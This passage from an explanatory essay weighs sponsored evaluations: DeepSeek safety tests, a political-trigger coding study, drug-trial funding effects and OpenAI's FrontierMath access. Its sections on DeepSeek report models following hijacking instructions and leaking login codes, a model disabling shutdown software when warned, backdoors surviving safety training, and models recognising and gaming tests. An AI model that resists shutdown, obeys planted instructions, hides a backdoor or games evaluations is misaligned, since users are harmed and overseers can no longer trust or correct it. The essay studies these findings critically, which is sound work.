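*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) sets out the full formula, which also divides each answer's effect by the answer's length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the example with five right answers, each token of a wrong answer 100 tokens long gets −1/100, or −0.01. Each token of a wrong answer 1,000 tokens long gets only −0.001, so the algorithm discourages it a tenth as strongly. Short right answers likewise get a stronger push than long ones, so the training favours shorter right answers and longer wrong ones.

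Liu and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation creates another bias by giving extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. In the example, the only right answer in ten scored three times as much as a right answer in an evenly split group. Without the division, it would score 1.8 times as much (0.9 against 0.5). Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), leaves out both divisions.

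Liu and colleagues were surprised to find the same length bias as in DeepSeek's algorithm in all the open-source PPO programs they examined, even though PPO's formula doesn't call for it. The division by length therefore looks more like a common habit among programmers than sabotage by DeepSeek. Users didn't need to settle DeepSeek's motives, because the correction works the same way regardless.

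Researchers who had used the original formula could check whether the bias had misled them. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), which compares what models learn from right and wrong answers, reports that repeating its experiments with the corrected formula produced the same trends. *λ-GRPO* (2025) argues that Dr. GRPO and a similar correction, DAPO, only partly remove the length bias. Anyone who can follow the mathematics can evaluate that claim without trusting DeepSeek.

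None of this is evidence that DeepSeek's models are safe. GRPO trains a model to give the kinds of answers that are rewarded, and an outsider who knows the formula still doesn't know which answers DeepSeek rewarded.

### The US government's tests

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. CAISI is part of NIST, the institute that standardised Dual EC. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared R1, R1-0528 (an updated R1) and V3.1 with three OpenAI models and one Anthropic model on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring models. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

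The largest differences were in security. In one kind of test, CAISI used a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model doesn't refuse it. In another, models working as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email, encountered malicious instructions designed to hijack them. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than the leading US models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives more detailed figures for hijacking and political content.

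| What the model did | DeepSeek model | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Answered overtly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Tried to send out two-factor login codes when hijacked | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Repeated misleading Chinese state narratives in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Repeated misleading Chinese state narratives in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |

According to NIST's summary, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading state narratives as the US models did. This is less alarming given that V3.1 did so in 5% of its English answers.

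CAISI had an interest in the outcome. Its duties under President Trump's AI Action Plan included evaluating Chinese models, and in the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The government has since renamed the centre, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's tasks assessing adversaries' systems and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. That doesn't mean the figures are wrong. A slightly unfair choice of questions can't explain a gap between 94% and 8%, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can try a public jailbreak on R1-0528.

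The comparison may still have favoured the US models in one respect. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, whereas the public can use GPT-5 and Opus 4 only through services to which the companies can add filters. CAISI says in its later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that it ran its security tests on US models with such filters switched on and on open-weight models without them. This makes sense for a buyer, who will get the products in roughly that form, but it means that part of the gap may come from the filters rather than the models. DeepSeek may also have put less effort into training its models to refuse. Neither explanation requires anyone to have weakened the models on purpose.

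When CAISI tested a newer model, V4 Pro, in April 2026, it had less freedom to choose flattering results because it had committed to its benchmarks beforehand. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best US models, but on the benchmarks DeepSeek had picked for its own report, the model looked only about two months behind. Committing in advance is a good reason to prefer CAISI's estimate, although CAISI could still have chosen benchmarks on which it expected US models to do well. In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda and disputes its separate claim that the gap is widening. An independent index shows the gap staying roughly constant.

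CAISI also reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 it had found the reverse. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5 mini, a US model, did the same work for 35% less. CAISI is supposed to promote American AI and had no obvious reason to invent the 2026 result, which makes that result somewhat more credible.

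Chinese testers, who don't share CAISI's interests, have found weaknesses too. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026 without money or special access from the company. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that when the model was warned of imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with only 2% when it was told to allow the shutdown. The following month, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) presented tests that DeepSeek had commissioned. The assessment found improvements but also safeguards that users could bypass, according to Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026). These studies covered newer models, so they don't confirm CAISI's 2025 figures, but they make it harder to dismiss all criticism of DeepSeek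 as American propaganda.

### Code written for Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a subtler problem. CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave R1 50 programming tasks and varied one line of the instructions. The plain version told the model it was an assistant that generates code. Other versions added whom the code was for, such as "a financial institution", or a political detail, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement banned in China. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of the 121 versions, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

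With the plain instructions, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open-source model, so R1's baseline was not unusually bad. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is closer to 43%, or 8 percentage points.

Each version produced 250 answers, so a rate of 27.2% means 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 under the plain instructions. The Tibet version is the only one of the 120 altered versions for which CrowdStrike gives a rate. If the true rate was 19% for all of them, there would be roughly a one-in-nine chance that at least one reached 27.2% by luck. But CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant increases for several triggers, including mentions of Uyghurs and the Falun Gong. Luck is a less likely explanation when the increases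 occur on topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

CrowdStrike used a language model to judge the code, which is another possible source of error. A human checked 85 of the answers and found that the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Random mistakes at that rate wouldn't create a difference between the Tibet and plain versions, but systematic mistakes could if political words in the code also affected the judge.

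The clearest result is that R1 refused to write code for the Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals had to come from the model itself.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. It might then write worse code for those groups without anyone intending it. Researchers call this side effect emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike adds that other companies' models may have triggers of their own.

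CrowdStrike sells security products and gains if customers worry about code from every AI model, so its explanation isn't against its own interest, even though it sounds generous towards DeepSeek. The better reason to take the explanation seriously is that it accounts for both the refusals and the bad code without assuming a plot.

### Backdoors that nobody has guessed

CrowdStrike found these triggers because it could guess which words to try. Someone who planted a backdoor could choose a trigger that no tester would think of. If the trigger were a three-word sequence from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be a trillion possibilities. Trying a different one in each of 30,250 prompts would cover about 3 in every 100 million.

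Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and several other institutions trained models to behave badly when a trigger appeared, then gave them standard safety training. The bad behaviour survived, most persistently in the largest models. Training on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the model look safer than it was. Because the researchers planted these backdoors themselves, their result shows that a backdoor could survive safety training but isn't evidence that any company's model has one.

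Detection methods have improved since then. Some examine the activity inside a model as it runs rather than only its answers, which usually requires access to the weights. But researchers have mostly tested these methods on backdoors planted by other researchers, which may be easier to find than one planted by a skilled designer who knows the methods. In 2026, a search that found no backdoor in a large model was therefore still only modest evidence that it had none.

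Chinese models have also been useful for research on detecting dishonesty in AI. *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* (Colville, 2026) describes a paper in which researchers tried to get two of these models, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, to reveal what they knew about censored political topics. Researchers usually have to build models that lie before they can test ways of detecting the lies, but these models already withheld information.

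Models that recognise a test cause a similar difficulty, since they may behave better in the test than in use. Fangcun warned that V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. This is a reason to be cautious about good results from either country.

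### National origin after the tests

A model's country of origin can be some evidence about its safety before anyone has tested it. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* argues that Western companies emphasise safety, while the Chinese Communist Party's desire for speed and influence leads DeepSeek to sacrifice it. CAISI's 2025 figures fit that account. But CAISI's 2026 report on GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, found that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks ever succeeded against it. When CAISI devised new attacks with an automated system, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed US ones. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models did. Anyone who assumed GLM-5.2 was easy to hijack because it is Chinese would have been wrong, and once the hijacking results are known, its nationality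 adds very little evidence about its resistance to those attacks.

Origin is still evidence about behaviour that nobody has tested, if there is a reason to think it affects that behaviour. The law on socialist values is a reason to expect some distortion in a new Chinese model's answers about Chinese politics, such as its account of Tibet, but not to expect errors in its arithmetic.

Backdoors are the hardest case, because a test that finds none barely changes anyone's initial estimate of whether one exists. A Chinese company might come under pressure from its government to plant one. But DeepSeek can't recall the copies of R1 that people have downloaded, and researchers can keep searching them for years with better methods, so anyone who hides a backdoor there risks its being found.

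The same doubt applies to closed models from US companies, and in some ways outsiders are worse placed to resolve it. They can't download and search the weights, and the company can change the model after a test. CAISI tested the capabilities of the leading US models using versions with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get. US companies can also face government pressure, since the NSA reportedly paid RSA to make Dual EC its default random number generator. An American defence contractor may have good reason to trust an American company more than a Chinese one, but a European hospital can't simply adopt that ranking, because its interests differ from the US government's.

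The hospital could run DeepSeek's model on its own servers, where DeepSeek can't see patients' data or alter the model. The hospital would have to add its own protection against jailbreaks and hijacking. A closed US model would come with more of that protection, but the hospital would have to send its data to the US company and rely on that company not to make the model worse.

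## Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Hospitals rely on companies in this way when they buy drugs, because manufacturers pay for many of the trials that doctors use to choose treatments. In medicine, though, researchers have counted how often results favour whoever paid for the study.

### The measured funding effect

A funding effect is the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor more often than other studies do. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* measures it for drugs and medical devices. The current edition, from 2017, draws on 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies with studies with other funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

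The review reports risk ratios. Each is the share of sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with that feature. The 95% confidence interval shows roughly which ratios are compatible with the data.

| Feature | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
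| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

If 50 out of 100 independent trials find that a drug works, the first ratio implies that about 64 out of 100 sponsored trials would (50 × 1.27), with an interval of 58 to 69. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence for this ratio as moderate and of the evidence on harms as very low. The interval for harms is so wide that sponsorship could make no difference to those findings or a large one.

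The 14 extra favourable results don't by themselves show how much less to trust a sponsored result. Suppose that 36 of the 50 favourable independent trials are of drugs that work. A doctor who believes one of these results will then be right 72% of the time. If the 14 extra results in the sponsored trials all come from drugs that don't work, a doctor who believes a favourable sponsored result will be right only 36 times in 64, or 56%. But companies may drop their weaker drugs before paying for a large trial. If the extra results all come from drugs that work, the doctor will be right 50 times in 64, or 78%, and should trust a favourable sponsored result slightly more than an independent one.

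Cochrane concludes that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but nobody assigned sponsors to drugs at random, so the first ratio may instead reflect sponsors having better drugs. The fourth ratio is harder to explain that way, because having better drugs is no reason to describe the results less accurately. If 90 out of 100 independent studies drew conclusions that agreed with their results, only about 75 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Readers can avoid this particular problem by reading the results and skipping the conclusions.

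The effect may differ between branches of medicine. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials in general and abdominal surgery* found 11 earlier studies of sponsorship in surgery. Five detected an association and six didn't. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically, so this is weak evidence either way.

Standard quality checks didn't explain the difference. Sponsored trials were no worse at randomising patients, hiding the next patient's assignment from recruiting staff, or following patients up. They were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). The review also found no difference in selective reporting of outcomes, but this is weak evidence. As Sterne points out, Cochrane's tool handled selective reporting badly, and reviewers often marked it "unclear".

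### How a well-run trial can favour its sponsor

The quality checks test whether a trial answered its question properly, but a sponsor can gain a lot by choosing the question. Suppose 30 out of 100 patients get relief from a placebo, 40 from a company's new painkiller and 45 from an older one. If the company tests its drug against the placebo, it can truthfully report that the drug works. Even if the trial is flawless, a doctor reading it won't learn that the older drug is better.

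Companies often avoid comparing their drug with a competing treatment. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of trials in which most of the industry-funded ones compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* summarises a survey of three major medical journals by Hughes and colleagues, which found that sponsored trials used placebos more often than other trials did. A placebo can be justified, for example when no effective treatment exists, so a reader needs to know something about the alternatives before objecting.

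A company could also make its drug look more effective by giving patients too low a dose of the competing drug, or make its side effects look milder by giving them too high a dose. It can choose an outcome that is convenient to measure, such as cholesterol. That trial will finish sooner than one that waits for heart attacks, but a drug can lower cholesterol without preventing heart attacks. A company that measures several outcomes can also change afterwards which one it presents as the main one. This is a form of selective reporting, as is leaving whole trials unpublished.

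Sponsors can even influence which causes of a disease researchers study. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* also describes a study of research projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% of the projects concerned lack of exercise, compared with 10% for highly processed food. This imbalance could exist even if every project was well run.

The best-known case in Sterne's talk is VIGOR, a Merck-sponsored trial of the company's painkiller Vioxx. Older drugs of this type could damage the stomach and gut. VIGOR compared Vioxx with one of them, naproxen, and showed clearly that Vioxx did less damage. But patients taking Vioxx also had about five times the risk of a heart attack (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 14.5). The paper, published in 2000, suggested that naproxen protects the heart and Vioxx doesn't. Of its 13 principal authors, 11 had financial ties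 to Merck and the other two worked there.

In May 2001 Merck issued a press release reaffirming that Vioxx was safe for the heart. It withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial showed an increased risk. By then an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

Sterne thinks that Merck's interests probably influenced the choice of naproxen. That may be true for the comparison of gut side effects, where an older drug was bound to look bad. But naproxen was an unlucky choice for Merck when it came to the heart. Other researchers pooled the trials in 2006 and found that Vioxx and similar drugs moderately raised the risk of vascular events, such as heart attacks. High doses of ibuprofen and diclofenac, two older painkillers, also raised the risk, but high doses of naproxen didn't. If Merck had picked diclofenac, Vioxx's danger to the heart might have been much harder to see.

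So the published data were right about both the gut and the heart, but the explanation was wrong. A doctor who dismissed the paper because Merck had paid for it would have missed the warning about the heart. It would have been better to accept the data and doubt the explanation that suited Merck, at least until someone tested whether naproxen protects the heart.

### An experiment on physicians

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, tested how much a sponsor's name affects doctors' judgement. They approached 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 took part. Each physician read three abstracts of trials of fictional drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The researchers varied the rigour of each trial (low, medium or high) by changing features such as its size, blinding and dropout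 rate. They also randomly varied the funding disclosure, so that an abstract named a large drug company, the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no funder.

The physicians recognised the better trials, and their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a high-rigour trial as after a medium-rigour one (odds ratio 3.07). Naming a company as the funder cut the odds by about a third compared with naming no funder (0.68), and by about half compared with naming the NIH (0.52). If half of the physicians were willing to prescribe a drug after an NIH-funded trial, about a third would be willing after the same trial if a company were named as the funder.

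The discount was about the same at every level of rigour. A rigorous sponsored trial therefore still impressed the physicians more than a medium one with no funder named, with odds about twice as high (3.07 × 0.68). They treated the funding as a reason for some doubt, not as decisive, so they weren't committing the genetic fallacy.

The experiment may exaggerate how much doctors discount company-funded trials in practice. According to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the blog of NEJM, which published the study, the physicians knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were interested in the role of funding. NEJM Clinician notes that the company-funded abstracts also disclosed the lead author's financial ties to the company, so part of the discount may have been due to those ties.

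Later experiments haven't found the same thing. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts of randomized controlled trials* (2014) found no evidence that such disclosures had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation of clinical trial results* (2019) found that disclosing industry funding made no difference to how Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of an invented antipsychotic. But psychiatrists who received company money or visits from company representatives found the trial more credible than their colleagues did.

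### Whether the discount was justified

Kesselheim and colleagues were worried by their own result. They argue, in a passage quoted by the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, that a trial's rigour should matter more than its funding when doctors decide whether to believe it. The journal's editor, Jeffrey Drazen, agreed, writing in an editorial called "Believe the Data" that doctors should judge a trial by the quality of the information in the full report.

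The reply in the NEJM post was that nobody can fit every decision about a trial into an abstract, or even an eight-page article. A trial can be large, randomised and blinded, with a long follow-up, and still have a weak comparison drug, a switched outcome or a similar trial that was never published. The physicians in the experiment had only the abstract, so they couldn't check for any of these. The reply seems right, and the Cochrane review supports it, because the funding effect remained after reviewers had checked the usual risk-of-bias items.

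But the physicians also rated the sponsored trials as less rigorous, and this part of the discount is harder to defend. The abstracts described the same designs regardless of who paid, and the real sponsored trials in Cochrane's review were at least as well run as the others on almost everything the reviewers checked. It would have been more accurate for the physicians to rate the trials as equally rigorous but be less sure that the sponsored ones told them what they needed to know.

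The right size for the discount is also uncertain. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* calls some discount rational if hidden problems are more common in sponsored research, but warns that a list of scandals doesn't show that they are. The earlier example of 100 trials gives a rough upper limit. If all the extra favourable results came from useless drugs, the odds that a drug works after a favourable trial would halve, from 36:14 to 36:28. The physicians' odds of being willing to prescribe were also about half what they were for the NIH trials. The agreement is partly luck, because the example's numbers are invented and willingness to prescribe isn't the same as belief. If many of the extra results came from better drugs, though, the physicians were too harsh.

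The discount might also shrink as trials get more rigorous, since a company can't easily repeat a huge trial until it gets the answer it wants. But greater size and better blinding don't correct a badly chosen comparison.

### Bero and Sterne

In 2013 Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the Cochrane review, argued that Cochrane's tool for assessing bias should include funding source as a standard item. Sterne argued that it shouldn't. *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias* quotes Bero's five reasons. She wrote that funding fits the definition of bias, that there is empirical evidence it affects results, and that the tool's existing items can't capture that effect. She added that kinds of bias can overlap, so overlap with another item is no reason to leave funding out, and that funding may bias the results even when companies paid for every study.

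The third reason is the most important, and the 2017 edition reached the same conclusion. The fifth is easy to overlook. Reviewers can often compare sponsored trials with independent ones, but not if there are no independent ones. Suppose a company paid for every trial of the painkiller in the earlier example and compared the drug only with placebos. Each trial might get a perfect score on the existing items, and someone looking at the ratings would have no warning that anything was missing.

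Sterne argued that the bias usually lies in the collection of trials, not in each published one. Similarly, he argued that when a trial's researchers leave out a result, such as one about side effects, the omission biases any later analysis of side effects that lacks it, but doesn't by itself bias the results they did report. VIGOR supports his view, because a "high risk of bias" label for Merck's funding would have applied equally to the finding about the gut and the finding about heart attacks, and both were right.

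He proposed dealing with poor comparisons by means of network meta-analysis, which combines trials of different drugs to compare drugs that nobody has tested against each other. In the painkiller example, the new drug helps 10 more patients in 100 than a placebo does, and the older one helps 15 more. The indirect comparison is therefore:

10 − 15 = −5

The new drug helps about 5 fewer patients in 100 than the older one, although no trial compared them. This estimate holds only if the patients in the two sets of trials were similar, and it can't correct for trials that a company never published.

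Bero seems right that the usual checks miss something, and Sterne seems right that giving every sponsored trial a bad mark is a poor way to record it. A reader couldn't tell from the mark whether to look for a missing trial or a weak comparison, or which sponsored trials to check first.

Cochrane's present practice is closer to Sterne's view. Cochrane requires its reviewers to assess randomised trials with a newer version of the tool, RoB 2. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2) versus the original RoB* lists the five kinds of bias RoB 2 covers, and funding isn't among them. RoB 2 also lacks the old tool's optional "other bias" category, which some reviewers had used for funding. *Antibiotics versus no treatment for asymptomatic bacteriuria in residents of aged care facilities* kept the old tool for this reason.

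Cochrane's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials* (TACIT) instead encourages reviewers to record any "notable concern" about conflicts of interest separately. Cochrane held an online training session on the tool in February 2026. TACIT gives Bero part of what she wanted, since readers can now see the concern even when companies paid for every trial.

### Trial registration

Sterne and Bero's disagreement matters less if outsiders can find out which trials a company has run. In 1999 the editors of the *BMJ* and the *Lancet* called the case for registering all trials "unanswerable", but little happened for five years. The *BMJ* offered an amnesty for unpublished trials, without much success. In September 2004, the month Merck withdrew Vioxx, several leading medical journals announced that they would no longer publish trials that hadn't been registered at the start.

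The rule works because companies must register a trial when it starts, before they know whether it will fail. They therefore have to register every trial whose success they might want to publish. If they could wait for the results, they could leave out the failed trials they wanted to hide, since they wouldn't need a journal to print them. By 2012, according to NEJM, the requirements also included naming the main outcomes in advance and reporting results within a year of the trial's end.

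Outsiders can therefore look for registered trials that never led to a paper, and check whether a published outcome is the one the company originally chose. This used to be much harder. Researchers needed internal company documents to find discrepancies in the reports of trials of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, and outsiders usually see such documents only when a lawsuit makes them public.

It is less clear how much registration has reduced the funding effect. Cochrane's 2012 edition gave a ratio of 1.32 for favourable results, and the 2017 edition gave 1.27. This difference does not show a decline, because the confidence intervals overlap and the newer figure includes older papers. The 2017 edition also covers only papers published up to February 2015, and many of those papers report trials that began before the journals' rule.

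Encouragingly, Hughes and colleagues' survey found that sponsored trials were more likely than others to have posted their results on the US government's public registry. But the survey covered only trials that had appeared in major journals, and the worry was about trials whose results are never published.

Registration also leaves the sponsor free to choose the question. The company with the new painkiller could register its placebo trial in advance, run it as planned and publish all the results. Doctors would then know no results were missing, but they would still need someone else to compare the new drug with the older drug.

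## Tests paid for or run by the company being tested

Doctors can get hold of a drug and compare it with another, but an AI developer is often the only one able to test its model before release, and it sometimes owns the test questions too. For example, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and could see most of the answers, though outsiders later checked some of OpenAI's results.

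### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, announced the math benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024 and added a harder set of problems, called Tier 4, in July 2025. Mathematicians wrote the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A model can reason at length and run short programs before submitting an answer, which a computer marks right or wrong.

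Epoch published only 12 of the original 350 FrontierMath problems, because a model trained on the answers could repeat them without being able to do the mathematics. Many of the mathematicians seem to have assumed that no AI company would see the rest. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a complaint posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2025, reports that Epoch had the mathematicians sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email each other about the problems. Many of them didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the work.

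Epoch AI set out the terms in its reply, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and owns them. It can see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was then preparing, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch can test any company's model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for this before the November announcement and got it shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and its FrontierMath score. Epoch then thanked OpenAI in its paper, but didn't explain the ownership or the access until the complaint appeared.

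Epoch's accounts of the contract differ slightly. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, answering the complaint, said the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing who the funder was and what the funder could see. Epoch later said nothing had stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both could be true if Epoch could mention a sponsor but not name it. Besiroglu said Epoch had told some mathematicians about funding from an unnamed AI lab.

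Epoch and OpenAI's secrecy wronged any mathematicians who would have refused to help OpenAI, even if every published score was accurate. The accuracy of the scores depends on what OpenAI did with its access.

### The score for o3

OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2%, The Decoder reported. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and found that it solved about 10%.

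Epoch, which hadn't been involved in OpenAI's tests, suggested several innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI may have given the model more computing time or better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its attempts. It may also have used different problems, since an earlier version of the benchmark had 180 and Epoch tested the released model on 290. The model had also changed. TechCrunch quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, as saying that the public version was "a different model" and that every version on sale was smaller than the one it had tested.

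The change of problems doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. The released o3 solved about 29 of the 290 problems, while a score of 25.2% on the original 180 means solving about 45. Assuming that the larger set contained the original 180, the released model solved at most about 29 of those, or 16%. Most of the rest of the gap probably came from differences in the model and the computing power.

OpenAI had partly disclosed this. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that o3 got over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it used a lot of computing power while answering. Dataconomy (2025) reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matches Epoch's 10%. But OpenAI led with the higher number, although a customer deciding whether to pay for o3 needed the lower one. Nobody outside the company can repeat the 25% result, because OpenAI never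 released the model that achieved it.

A similar gap appeared when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that this score relied on special software that other developers couldn't use, and that Astra got 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. Both scores were for the same model, so this time outsiders could see how much the software had contributed.

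### Whether seeing the answers helped

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Several people who commented on the complaint told Epoch to get this in writing. A mathematician who had contributed problems pointed out that a written promise might not be much better, since outsiders would have no obvious way to check whether OpenAI had kept it.

A company can also gain from having the questions without training on them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that its developers have 50 versions of a model, each able to solve 10% of problems like these in the long run, and that they try all 50 on the same 180 problems. Luck would spread the scores by a couple of percentage points:

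standard deviation = √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 180) ≈ 2.2 points

The luckiest of 50 versions would typically score about 15%, which is 2.25 standard deviations above the average. Announcing only that version's score would be much like what the source did when it published one pass from ten tests. Luck alone wouldn't raise the score from 10% to 25%, but developers who kept adjusting the model to suit the problems could raise it further than luck would.

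Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said at the time that he personally thought the 25% score was legitimate and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it. His claim about incentives seems too generous, since OpenAI was about to sell the model. Glazer added that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen.

Epoch AI has since published such comparisons for later models. The table's figures come from its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

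| OpenAI model and problem set | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, the opposite of what one would expect from cheating. The result for Tiers 1–3 was the reverse. Epoch says neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps is statistically significant, but OpenAI lacked the solutions to only 53 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, so that comparison is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ten-point gap runs from roughly −5 to +25 points, so a considerable advantage is still possible. OpenAI could also read those 53 questions, and might have paid its own mathematicians to solve them.

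The Tier 4 problems that Epoch held back might be easier than the others. Testing another company's model on both groups would help check this, because no other company has the solutions to either. If Anthropic's Claude also did much better on the held-back problems, the difference in OpenAI's scores would probably come from the problems' difficulty and would be weak evidence about OpenAI's conduct.

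Testing can expose even the problems that are held back. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, Epoch has to send the questions to those servers, and a developer that kept records could collect them. Commenters disagreed about how likely this was, but Epoch took the risk seriously enough to run DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers "for data security".

### Wrong answers in the answer key

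Many FrontierMath problems contained errors while people were worrying about who could see the answers. Epoch AI once knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and cautiously assumed a true rate of 10%. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a second version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350.

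These errors mostly lowered models' scores for good work. In one of the published problems, for instance, the printed question wasn't the one its author had intended, and several models had answered the printed question correctly.

OpenAI's funding seems unrelated to the mistakes, which affected every company. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the scores rose on the corrected version, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The old version was therefore roughly right for choosing between two models, but badly misleading about how far AI was from solving research problems. Being suspicious of OpenAI would not have prevented that misjudgment.

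Anthropic's model then took first place on the benchmark that OpenAI had paid for, scoring 88% on the corrected Tier 4 against about 75% for OpenAI's, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Any advantage OpenAI got from its access wasn't enough to keep it ahead. OpenAI regained the lead in September with Astra, for which it announced a score of 98%. Astra soon solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

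Even when a problem has no errors, a correct answer doesn't always demonstrate the ability its author wanted to test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem after apparently finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Epoch allows models to search the web, so this was within the rules.

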